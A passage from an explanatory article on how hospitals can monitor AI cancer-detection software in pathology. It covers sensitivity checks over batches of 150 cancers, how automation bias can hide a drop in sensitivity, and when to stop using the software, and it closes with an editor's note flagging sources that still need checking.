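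Staff can test a software update by running the new version on stored images, so that only the software differs. They can test a new scanner by rescanning a fixed set of glass slides. Stain fades with age, so they have to renew the set from time to time and scan it on the old and new scanners on the same day.

### How many cancers it takes to notice a fall

Suppose a network's sensitivity is 95%, and the hospital wants to know if it drops to 90%. The hospital reviews the network's answers for each batch of 150 consecutive cancers and raises an alarm if the network missed 13 or more.

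| True sensitivity | Expected misses in 150 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.5 | 4% |
| 90% | 15 | 75% |

A hospital with 1,000 cancers a year collects 150 in about eight weeks, and one with 200 a year takes nine months. Detecting a fall to 92% with similar reliability would take between 350 and 400 cancers. Smaller hospitals could pool their results if they use the same version of the network and the same scanner. Repeated checks also produce false alarms. With six or seven checks a year, the larger hospital would have roughly a one in four chance of at least one false alarm.

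Automation bias can hide the drop in sensitivity that this check is meant to detect. Suppose sensitivity has dropped to 90%, so the software misses 100 of 1,000 cancers. Pathologists who trust it find only 50 of those, and the other 50 patients receive a false benign report. The log then contains 950 cancers, of which the software flagged 900, so sensitivity appears to be 94.7% and nobody would raise an alarm.

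To find such cases, the hospital can ask a pathologist to reread a random sample of cases reported as benign, without seeing the software's output. If 2% of the cases reported as benign contain cancer, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The hospital can also look for patients whose cancer was found later.

### When to stop

The hospital should write its rules for stopping before it starts using the software, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. Some events justify stopping immediately, such as an untested update or scanner, a failed check on the fixed slides, or an obvious cancer that the software classified as benign with high confidence. An alarm from the 150-case check is weaker evidence, so the hospital should promptly review the missed cases and their scanners, stain batches and tumour types. It should suspend use if the review finds a common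 cause or the next 150-case check also raises an alarm.

How quickly a hospital can stop using the software depends on the software's role. If it is a second reader, pathologists can carry on without it the same day. If it reports some cases alone, the hospital needs enough pathologists to take those cases back, and may not have them if it cut posts when it introduced the software. The hospital should also have pathologists reread the cases the software cleared since the last successful check. Before restarting, it should repeat the local test with the repaired version, using slides that were not used in the repair.

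<!-- For the editor: (1) The brief asks for the EU AI Act's postponed high-risk duties and the date that governs medical devices. None of the supplied pages covers this, so I could not check the date and left the Act out. (2) The passages on predetermined change control plans and CONSORT-AI rest on general knowledge, not on a supplied page, and need a source check. (3) The association's page (S9) showed only the authors and part of the abstract. The details credited to Silberman and colleagues, and the passages on US and EU device rules, come from the full-text copy marked "background only". -->
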